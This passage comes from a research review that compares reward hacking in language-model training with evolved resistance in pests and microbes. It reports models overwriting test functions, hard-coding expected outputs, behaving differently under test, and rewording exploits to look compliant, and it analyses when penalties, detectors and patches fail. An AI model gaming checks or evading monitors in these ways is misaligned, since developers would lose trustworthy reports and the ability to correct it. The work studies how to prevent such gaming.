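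Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had simply seen too few gamed examples by fixing the dataset at 2,000 examples and making 5%, 10% or 20% of them gamed. The three small models in this comparison all started gaming later at 5% than at the higher proportions. Llama3.2-3B ended at a gaming rate of about 80% at all three proportions. The other two levelled off at about 19% (Qwen2.5-3B) and 40% (Qwen2.5-Coder-3B) when 5% of the examples were gamed, and at 45–52% at the higher proportions.

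The proportion of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on about 190 gamed examples among 15,599, but reached 80% after fine-tuning on 100 among 2,000. We would expect this if fine-tuning sets a starting share for selection to work on. The result differs from earlier research on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset.

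The honest examples may also have reduced gaming. Qwen2.5-3B gamed about 60% of puzzles after direct reinforcement learning, but only 19% when it was first given a dataset of 95% honest examples. The comparison is rough because the two runs also differed in other ways.

The form of the gaming is further evidence of where it came from. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained with o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test in almost every gamed attempt. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without them, always changed the target and never the test. Biologists trace resistance in a similar way, by checking whether the DNA around a resistance gene matches a possible source population. The evidence here is weaker because the two models also differ in size, but it suggests that Qwen2.5-7B inherited its method from o4-mini's solutions rather than finding it independently.

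Training also made the models more likely to cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test, which suggests that it gave them a broader tendency to exploit tests. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated. The cheating rate rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both stages of training, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were lower, between 10% and 14%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with human reviewers in some cases.

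### Removing the examples beforehand

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to gaming. In one, they deleted the gamed examples before fine-tuning. In another, they subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever the model gamed the test. They also tried adding a mild or strict warning to the prompt, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model to use the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards.

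| Remedy | Gaming | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting gamed examples | Near zero throughout | Reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy |
| Penalties | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Settled near 0.4 |
| Strict warning | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |

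All of these remedies reduced gaming, but the true reward shows that the strict warning also destroyed the skill the training was meant to teach. Penalties preserved the skill, and their effect carried over to other tasks, reducing cheating by Qwen2.5-7B from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

Deleting the examples worked best, even though the loophole stayed open and gaming would have earned as much reward as before. A designer can therefore protect a constraint by making circumvention rarer before there is any selection pressure on it. Here that meant removing about 1.2% of the data and checking each example once against the true reward, which was easy because anyone can verify arithmetic. Penalties need a detector throughout training, though here it only had to check whether the model had edited the puzzle or the test.

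Hawkins and colleagues give similar advice about pests. Quarantine can contain a new mutation still confined to a small area, but it does little against a variant that already exists across the pest's whole range. Farmers then have to reduce the selection pressure in each region. Deleting examples likewise helps when they are the source of the circumvention, but it could not have helped with the two models that learned to game the test without seeing any.

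Fine-tuning a model on poorly filtered solutions can make it less accurate. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) trained models on tasks with a loophole, stopped before hacking became dominant, and then fine-tuned them on a filtered selection of solutions. In one test, the starting model had a true accuracy of 19.6%. Fine-tuning on solutions selected by an existing detector reduced this to 15.4%, slightly worse than the 15.9% from solutions selected at random.

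Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, fine-tuned a model only on solutions filtered to exclude hacks, and it hacked more afterwards. They used context distillation, in which a model writes answers under one prompt and then trains on them under another. Half of the solutions included reasoning that mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. The filter removed the hacks but seems to have left much of the thinking that leads to them. A developer who collects honest solutions under an ordinary prompt would not necessarily run into this problem.

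Large developers also struggle with volume. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Developers can fix an environment so that it no longer rewards circumvention, or filter out examples of circumvention, but either way they have to find the fault first.

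Anthropic could also reduce the supply of circumventing behaviours after training had started. In February it noticed that a model was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to win a reward for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, which had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing. A farmer cannot restore last year's insects in this way. If Anthropic had not also changed the environments, the same selection would probably have produced the same habits again.

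Developers can also add training examples. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes turning cases of reward hacking from early experiments into new examples for an intermediate stage of training. For software repair tasks, the developers also deleted later versions of the code from the project's history so that an agent could not copy the published repair.

### Circumvention that starts near zero

The most serious challenge to relying on supply is that some models begin with almost no circumvention and learn it anyway. The model in *Steering RL Training* learned to overwrite its tests without seeing any demonstrations. Its prompt included the name of the function that ran the tests, but not the fact that the model could replace that function.

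Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) looks at starting frequency more directly. The company trained a billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
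| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. The delays support the second claim, but the first goes further than the data. Every share in the table is consistent with a count out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" had appeared once. At that rate, it would turn up about once every five steps in batches of 128. The experiment therefore tested behaviour that was rare but still available for selection, and it doesn't show what happens to behaviour a hundred or a thousand times rarer.

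Starting frequency is also a poor predictor when other conditions vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when hacking first reached half of all attempts. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Sampling more attempts per problem could make them reach it sooner, presumably because rare hacks are found earlier. Putting the easy problems first could have the same effect, perhaps because fewer correct answers compete with the hacks later in training. Four problem orders that the researchers designed and chose with the help of a simulator delayed that point by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

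In one of their environments, most of the attempts that passed only the example tests were ordinary wrong answers. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. The most common fault before training therefore did not predict which one would dominate.

In other cases, hacking hardly spread at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with errors that a weak test had missed.

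Lack of ability does not seem to explain this. EleutherAI fine-tuned larger models on 13 of its 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35% of these. When not asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A model can therefore know how to circumvent a constraint and still rarely try. It is less clear why a smaller Qwen 3 model started hacking so readily in *Steering RL Training*. The reason may be that one trick earned reward on every problem there, while EleutherAI's setup divided the reward among many kinds of exploit.

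Developers who want to rely on a low supply of circumventing behaviour need to measure that supply, and counting hacks may not be enough. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models during training with a fixed set of answers that earned the proxy reward but failed the true one. The resulting score began rising about 40 training steps before the hacking rate did, and it predicted later hacking while hacking was still rare. EleutherAI has tried to estimate the probability of a hack before it appears. It gave the model opening lines of reasoning that make the hack more likely, then corrected for their effect. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

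An AI agent that remembers its earlier attempts may need to find a hack only once. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave agents a persistent memory and had them play a series of games. Two of the five models never hacked. The other three often needed several games to discover a hack, but after using one they almost always hacked again. The agents changed their behaviour through memory, without further training, so a low hacking rate early in such a series is weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

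Circumvention also spreads fastest when there are no honest solutions to compete with it. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. An early model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference program it was meant to improve on. When it could not write a correct program of its own, these copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward. The developers switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, which succeeded honestly more often. It still found a subtler shortcut, rewriting the trivial operations and leaving those that took the most computation to the existing library, so the developers had to tighten the check again.

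## What happens when loopholes are closed one at a time

The usual response to specification gaming, as in *Kevin*, is to close the loophole and resume training. The selection model predicts that this will work only when no remaining loophole earns more reward than doing the task as intended.

Suppose honest attempts earn 0.6 on average, and the model can find four loopholes worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Selection favours the first until the developer closes it, then the second, then the third. The fourth earns less than honest attempts, so three repairs are enough. If the honest average had meanwhile risen to 0.95, one repair would have been enough. Gaming also dies down for a while after each repair, because the next loophole starts out rare and takes time to spread, so a drop in gaming is weak evidence that the problem is over.

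### Ofria's experiment

The clearest case comes from digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional errors, and compete for resources. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on how these digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to separate this benefit from that of robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving at all.

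Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and tested the mutant in isolation to measure how quickly it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population.

Replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise because the organisms had evolved a way to pass the test. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms halted replication when they received them. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

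Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors then replicated faster.

The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

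### Why tracking lineages worked

The isolated test measured an organism's behaviour briefly, but the organism benefited from how it behaved in a different setting. Any trait that slowed replication during the test but not afterwards could spread. Randomising the inputs removed the cue that distinguished the two settings, but an organism that varied its behaviour at random could still replicate slowly in the test and quickly afterwards.

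The log-odds formula shows why catching some of the mutants was not enough. Suppose a variant gains 0.1 in log-odds per generation, and a test at birth removes half of the mutants that carry it. The test lowers the variant's starting log-odds by 0.69, which delays its spread by about seven generations. Removing 99% of them would delay it by about 46 generations. Any mutants the test misses keep their full advantage and pass it on.

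Lineage tracking removed the advantage itself, because Ofria was now measuring replication in the main environment, which was also what selection rewarded. An organism could avoid deletion only by replicating no faster than its ancestors, as Ofria wanted.

Few designers can copy this repair directly. Ofria could express the unwanted outcome as one number and measure it for every organism, whereas a developer often uses a proxy reward because the true reward is too expensive to measure. The case is better evidence about the order of events than about their speed, because Lehman and colleagues give no replication rates or generation counts for it, so we cannot estimate a selection coefficient.

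*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents the experiment as a real example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well under test and badly once it is free. Bostrom's AI behaves well at first because it has worked out that this will get it released. Ofria's organisms could not plan, but mutation and selection alone produced the same pattern. A system that behaves differently in testing and in use is therefore not necessarily reasoning about the test.

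Circumvention may also leave no trace apart from its effects. Dharna and colleagues compare Ofria's digital organisms with Claude 3 Opus, a language model that remarked in an answer that someone might have planted an odd sentence to test it. The organisms made no such remarks, and Ofria noticed the problem only because their replication rates were rising.

### Repairs that led to another exploit

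Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, a creature scored well by being a tall tower that never moved. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then improved their scores almost tenfold. These had evolved a heavy head on a long pole, and they fell head-first while swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

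In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each arrangement with the physicists' energy model. The search put every atom at the same point, which is physically impossible but had very low energy in the model. The physicists ruled this out, and the next search broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

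Closing loopholes worked better in automated program repair. GenProg, which evolves fixes for faulty software, favours programs that pass more tests. In one project, the researchers limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In another, it repaired a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working programs in all these cases.

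Baker and colleagues encountered a longer sequence of loopholes when they trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. For a while the teams developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for, with hiders blocking doorways and seekers climbing ramps. Then the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get into shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the outer wall.

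The first repair did stop the hiders from running away. The later exploits relied on faults that had always been in the simulated physics. Those exploits probably had no chance to spread earlier, because the hiders always won by running away. Closing a dominant loophole can therefore reveal others that already existed.

Dharna and colleagues also describe two exploits in a test of teamwork based on the game *StarCraft II*. Agents rewarded for damage let their enemies' shields recover so they could damage the shields again. Agents also left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues present the second exploit as appearing after the first was fixed. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, places it in early experiments that did not use the damage reward, so the two may not form a sequence.

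### Repairs that were enough

Other loopholes needed only one repair, and comparing them with the earlier cases helps to explain why.

Like Krcah's creatures, Karl Sims's simulated creatures evolved to fall. Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, which produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before the reward for movement began, so that falling from a tall starting position no longer earned anything. Krcah had changed which part of the body counted, but a creature could still score by falling.

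Randomisation only partly worked for Ofria, but it solved a problem in an experiment on learning. Simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so some agents scored well by reversing their last response and ignoring almost everything they sensed. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order. In Ofria's experiment, random inputs hid the test, but organisms still benefited from replicating faster after it.

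The table lists six more cases where a single repair seems to have fixed the problem. The last comes from Lehman and colleagues, and the others come from Dharna and colleagues.

| System | How it scored well | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a fusion reactor | Used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine | Removed those coils from its options |
| Robotic claw that people judged on video | Hovered between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping it | Added visual cues to depth |
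| Generator of programming puzzles | Described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills | Showed the labelling model only the code |
| Agent that earned reward for unfamiliar game screens | Stayed near animated water and flowers | Raised the threshold for counting a screen as new |
| Search for prompts that draw unsafe answers from a model | Misled the scoring model into rating safe answers as unsafe | Compared answers with one another instead of scoring each alone |
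| Robots in a video game | Walked up walls meant as obstacles | Fixed a bug in the game engine |

We can call a repair a symptom patch if it blocks one form of circumvention but leaves the source of its reward in place. A mechanism repair removes that source by changing the reward or the environment. Krcah's new score and Ofria's random inputs were symptom patches. Letting Sims's creatures settle and tracking lineages were mechanism repairs. Growers have no obvious mechanism repair, because they cannot stop a crop from being food.

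A patch that treats only the symptom can still work if honest behaviour is the next most rewarding option. After the novelty threshold was raised, the agent still earned a reward for any unfamiliar screen, and Dharna and colleagues warn that similar fixes may only move the problem to other sources of novelty. In this game, however, the best remaining way to find new screens was to explore the map, as the designer wanted.

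Developers can sometimes even leave a loophole open. OpenAI trained agents to play *Minecraft* with rewards for obtaining certain items. One agent exploited a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being made. The item earned the reward but couldn't be used to make anything else, so the agent never progressed. An agent that started from a model of the first few minutes of human play avoided this problem. The researchers attribute this to its stronger existing habit of making real tools, which it needed to earn the larger rewards that came later.

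Calling a repair a mechanism repair just because it worked is circular. Researchers can avoid this by asking, before training resumes, whether a system that did the same unwanted thing in a slightly different way would still be rewarded. For Krcah's second score, the answer was yes. That is easier to see in hindsight, and Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable such results were.

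### What the anecdotes can show

These collections are poor evidence of how often repairs fail. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues selected 26, 16 of them newly documented. A loophole that a researcher closed in an afternoon, with no further trouble, is less likely to appear because it makes a dull story.

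Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that researchers often solve gaming through repeated repairs, and that a repair may lead to a different exploit that also needs repairing. Lehman adds that researchers tend to regard gaming as their own mistake and leave it out of their papers, which usually describe only the final version of an experiment. The problem may therefore be more common than the scientific record suggests.

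The anecdotes show that both outcomes happen. They also show that the absence of gaming may depend on how strong the search is. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, an agent reached a difficult goal in 40% of attempts by making its character hallucinate, so that an ordinary monster sometimes looked like the one it had to find. None of the earlier algorithms tested on that task had found the trick. A constraint that has survived years of use may not yet have been tested against a learner capable of getting around it.

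### SocioHack

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests how repeated patching affects a learning system by applying the same procedure to SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two recreate real regulations, on subjects such as share trading, drug patents and airline tickets, as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell the planted cases in fictional worlds.

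In each round, a language model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, and writes a plan for getting a high score. A second model, the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a list the first model cannot see, works out their consequences under fixed rules, and calculates a score. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns a reward that rises with its rank in that round, plus a bonus if it beats the best score so far. The system then turns each successful exploit into a written patch, adds it to the rules, and updates the first model by reinforcement learning.

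The reward never measures whether a plan serves the regulation's purpose, and the model is not told to look for loopholes. The researchers removed the real amendments at the start and later used them to score the model's exploits. Recall is the share of these amendments that at least one of the model's exploits matched, and precision is the share of its exploits that matched an amendment.

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that generate the same number of plans but leave the model's parameters unchanged.

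| Method, on the 32 historical regulations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, with patches after each round | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| One large sample of plans, with no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search that combines and mutates text | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches after each round | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, with the fewest false leads. Repeated prompting with patches came last, so Liu and colleagues conclude that patches alone do not push a model towards new loopholes. On their account, the model keeps searching because its parameters change.

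However, the lead over a single large sample is only 7.5 percentage points. The model could already find more than half of the loopholes before any training on these tasks, so most of the circumvention was standing variation. The regulations and their amendments are also public, so the model's original training text may have described some of these loopholes, and the "rediscovery" may be partly recall.

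Reinforcement learning had no such lead on the other two sets. On the planted loopholes it reached 51.95%, against 52.39% for evolutionary search. On the fictional versions it reached 52.10%, against 60.60% for the single large sample. Liu and colleagues suggest that these rule systems each centre on one planted weakness, so little is left to find once a patch closes it. If they are right, training matters most where there are many loopholes and the next one is hard to see until the first is closed.

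Training on real regulations also carried over to the planted and fictional sets. A model trained only on the historical set beat models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 points on each. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions. Still, the result fits the suggestion in *Physics of RL* that training can spread a general habit of looking for loopholes.

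The same training procedure worked on four other models, which recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments. In the drug-patent case, the main model's early exploits followed the order of the real reforms. It first exploited a gap that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then others that proposed laws would address. Liu and colleagues describe this order as a tendency and do not expect it everywhere.

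### Penalties and other defences in SocioHack

Liu and colleagues also varied the penalties in the scoring rules. In a social-media environment, for example, a plan loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if it suspends the account. The researchers multiplied all deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall. Even at 20 times the original penalties, the model found most of the historical loopholes.

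Raising the penalties in SocioHack did little because the deductions applied to bad outcomes such as a suspension. A plan that exploited a loophole without causing those outcomes lost nothing, however large the multiplier. In the number game, the penalties applied to the gaming itself, and larger penalties reduced it further.

Changes to the training method did little better. The researchers tested them in three historical environments, covering share trading, international tax and bankruptcy, where recall averaged 0.70 without any defence.

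| Defence | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Less varied sampling (temperature 0.3) | 0.57 |
| More varied sampling (temperature 1.5) | 0.80 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model, five strengths | 0.67–0.73 |
| Reward for keeping outputs varied, three strengths | 0.63–0.73 |
| Resetting the trained part of the model every three steps | 0.67 |

The best defence made the model's plans less varied, which also restricts its search for good plans. Every score for an individual environment is a multiple of 0.1, which would fit ten amendments in each. If there were ten, this defence reduced the loopholes found from 21 to 17 out of 30. With only three environments, some of that difference could be chance.

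The drift penalty achieved little, although the formula for the optimal policy implies that a strong enough one limits how far any behaviour can spread. One reason is probably that many of these loopholes were already common in the original model's plans, so staying close to it did not exclude them. Another is that recall counts a loophole as found if a single plan exploits it, regardless of how many others do. A defence could make circumvention much less frequent without changing recall, so SocioHack is better evidence about which loopholes training can uncover than about how quickly a constraint erodes.

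### A hundred rounds of patches

Most SocioHack runs lasted ten rounds. Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical environments to 100 rounds to see whether patching would eventually eliminate the loopholes.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
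| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Many later plans used the same underlying exploit as earlier ones but described it in language that sounded more compliant. This was clearest for drug patents and credit cards. Many of the patches were symptom patches. Liu and colleagues explain that these prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left the incentive to use it in place.

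They conclude that finding and patching loopholes becomes a continuing contest, but the table supports a more mixed conclusion. Scores peaked by round 50 in every environment, and in four of the five no plan passed in the last round. The accumulated patches made circumvention less rewarding but did not stop the model from trying. It is less clear that they improved the rules, because dozens of patches written in response to exploits could also exclude honest plans.

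When Liu and colleagues asked the model to recognise its own exploits, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found, so this check would not have solved the problem. The model was better at spotting exploits with obvious legal or ethical implications than ones that depended on ambiguous procedures.

All these results depend on one model acting as simulator and judge. The judge's decisions about whether an exploit matched an amendment agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases, although the two initial reviewers agreed with each other on only 83% of them. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of the actions that the simulator inferred from the plans. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that broad plans may receive too much credit. One single-paragraph airline plan matched nine of the ten real amendments. No institution had to respond to any of these plans, so the results are little evidence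 of how much damage such a model would do outside the simulation.

### When repeated patching converges

The evidence from software tests is more encouraging. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from collections that developers use to train and evaluate AI agents. In 323 of them (16%), leading models could pass the test without doing the work. Many of these tasks had several independent loopholes, so closing one left the others open.

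The researchers then automated the repairs. One model looks for a way to cheat, and a second changes the test to block it. The system then uses an honest attempt at the task to check that the new test still accepts a real solution, and discards the change if the attempt fails. The cycle repeats until the first model can no longer cheat or the system reaches a limit on rounds.

On KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, this reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero. The success rate of a stronger model that had to find its own exploits fell from 76% to zero. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of computer tasks, the known exploits still succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%, and the stronger model's success rate fell from 39% to 17%.

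Much of the difference probably comes from how the tests were structured. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment used the same checking program, so a fix found on one task could protect the rest. Terminal Bench tasks shared some standard code, but each also had its own tests, which could have their own faults.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that repeated repairs can succeed. On four collections of agent tasks, their system reduced the share of tasks that an AI could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four collections had no known loopholes left after at most three rounds. The researchers had chosen these four because their basic design was sound. The design faults they list elsewhere include letting the agent and the test share an environment and leaving the answers where the agent can read them. Separating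 the agent from the test would be a mechanism repair, since it removes a whole class of exploits at once.

These experiments measured whether a model could cheat when asked to, but did not train a model against the repaired tests. They show how many loopholes remain within reach for selection to act on. A score of zero also depends on how capable the model searching for loopholes is. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar procedure that can stop early if the attacking model fails to earn the reward, even though a more capable model might have succeeded.

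Repairs can also block legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by checking each change against one standard solution instead of a fresh attempt by a model. That solution did not use a legitimate method of loading code that other solutions needed. The system blocked this method along with the real exploits, and no one noticed at the time.

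## How strong a penalty has to be

A developer who can recognise gaming but cannot close the loophole behind it may still be able to make gaming less rewarding by penalising it each time. The penalty has to be large enough to reverse the selection pressure, but not so large that it damages the skill the developer wants. Doctors face a similar choice with drug doses, and biologists disagree about which dose best prevents resistance.

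### The dispute over dose

*The uncertain role of substandard and falsified medicines* traces the traditional advice, "hit hard and hit early", to Paul Ehrlich in 1913. A high dose kills susceptible microbes quickly, which leaves fewer to produce resistant mutants. It may also kill mutants that are only partly resistant.

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, argue that a high dose also helps resistant microbes spread. Susceptible microbes hold resistant ones back by using up resources and provoking the immune system. In what biologists call competitive release, killing the susceptible microbes removes this competition and lets any fully resistant microbe already present multiply.

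In their model, resistance emerges with probability 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard:

H = ∫ m·π dt − n·ln(1 − π₀)

Here m is the rate at which susceptible microbes produce resistant mutants, and π is the chance that such a mutant multiplies instead of dying out. The integral adds up this risk over the whole treatment. The last term is the risk from the n resistant microbes present at the start, each with a chance π₀ of multiplying. A higher dose lowers m but usually raises π. An extreme dose would reduce π to zero by killing even the resistant microbes, but the patient might not tolerate it.

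The hazard is therefore greatest at some intermediate dose, and the best choice is either the highest dose the patient can tolerate or the lowest that works. Day and Read simulated the same infection twice, changing only how well the drug worked against the resistant strain. The highest tolerable dose was the better choice if it held that strain back; otherwise, the lowest effective dose was better. Low doses led to more outbreaks of resistance, but most were too small to matter, while the few after high doses were very large.

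Later tests support the idea of a worst dose in the middle, but not a general rule about which end is best. Reding, Catalán and colleagues (2021), in *The Antibiotic Dosage of Fastest Resistance Evolution*, grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* at eleven doses of an antibiotic for a week. It adapted fastest close to the dose that just stops growth. This peak disappeared after genetic changes to a pump that expels the drug, but came back with longer treatment. In mice with malaria, *Effect of drug dose and timing of treatment* found no benefit from higher doses before the treatment itself became toxic. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculate that containing an infection can sometimes more than double the time until treatment fails, compared with trying to eliminate it. (Bt crops also rely on a high dose, but mainly to kill insects with only one copy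 of a resistance gene.)

### When a penalty is large enough

The equivalent calculation for training is simpler. Suppose that passing a test earns 1, that an honest attempt passes with probability q, and that a hack always passes. A detector flags a share d of the hacks and a share f of the honest attempts, and each flag costs P. A hack then earns 1 − dP on average and an honest attempt earns q − fP, so selection favours honesty when

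P > (1 − q) / (d − f)

With a perfect detector, the penalty only has to exceed 1 − q, the rate at which honest attempts fail. This may be why penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 were enough in the number game, where a model could learn to solve nearly 80% of the puzzles honestly. But on a problem the model never solves honestly, the penalty has to exceed the whole reward for passing. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a penalty that is large enough on average can still be too small to discourage hacking on the hardest problems.

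*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of penalties on Qwen3-8B, a language model prompted to take shortcuts on programming problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. A detector also scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiplied this score by a penalty weight and subtracted the result from the reward.

| Penalty weight | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Share of all attempts that passed honestly |
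|---|---|---|
| None | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

The two weakest penalties were used with a harder training set, which included problems with faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass. A weight of 10 reduced cheating to 1–3% on the same set, so the training problems do not explain the difference between weak and strong penalties. Jiang and colleagues point out that at a weight of 1 or less, a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure.

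A penalty weight of 1 is close to the threshold, so selection in either direction should be slow. At this weight, cheating fell to zero in six runs that continued past step 260. With a different detector at the same weight, about half of the passing solutions still involved cheating.

The formula also covers gaming that the detector misses. As d falls towards f, the necessary penalty grows without limit. If the detector flags one kind of hack less often than it flags honest work, a larger penalty makes that hack more attractive. Such a hack is like a microbe that no safe dose can suppress. In SocioHack, for instance, multiplying the deductions by 20 had little effect because they did not apply to most loopholes.

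A detector's average accuracy doesn't show whether it misses some kinds of hack more than others. If it misses 10% of hacks at random, every kind faces the same expected penalty. But if it always misses one kind that makes up 10% of hacks and catches the rest, that kind keeps its full reward and can spread.

Competitive release, in which killing susceptible microbes leaves resistant ones with few competitors, should be a smaller danger in training than in medicine. When training penalises one hack, honest attempts can still compete with the next hack. This protection depends on the model being able to do the task and on the detector rarely flagging honest work.

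### Penalties and screening on overwritten tests

The most detailed comparison comes from the experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to pass coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The researchers published a first benchmark in December 2025 and a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), in November 2026.

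The first benchmark used 992 training problems and 200 steps of GRPO, with three runs of each setup differing only in random seed. A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for the right format. Without any intervention, hacking began in every run within about 100 steps, and the final models hacked about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for models trained without the loophole.

The researchers tried several detectors: the true labels, the true labels with random errors that reduced their accuracy to 90% or 70%, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and a second language model acting as judge. They used each detector in two ways. The penalty subtracted 3 points from flagged attempts, which cancelled the reward for passing. Screening left flagged attempts out of the update, so the update did not directly change their probability.

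| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
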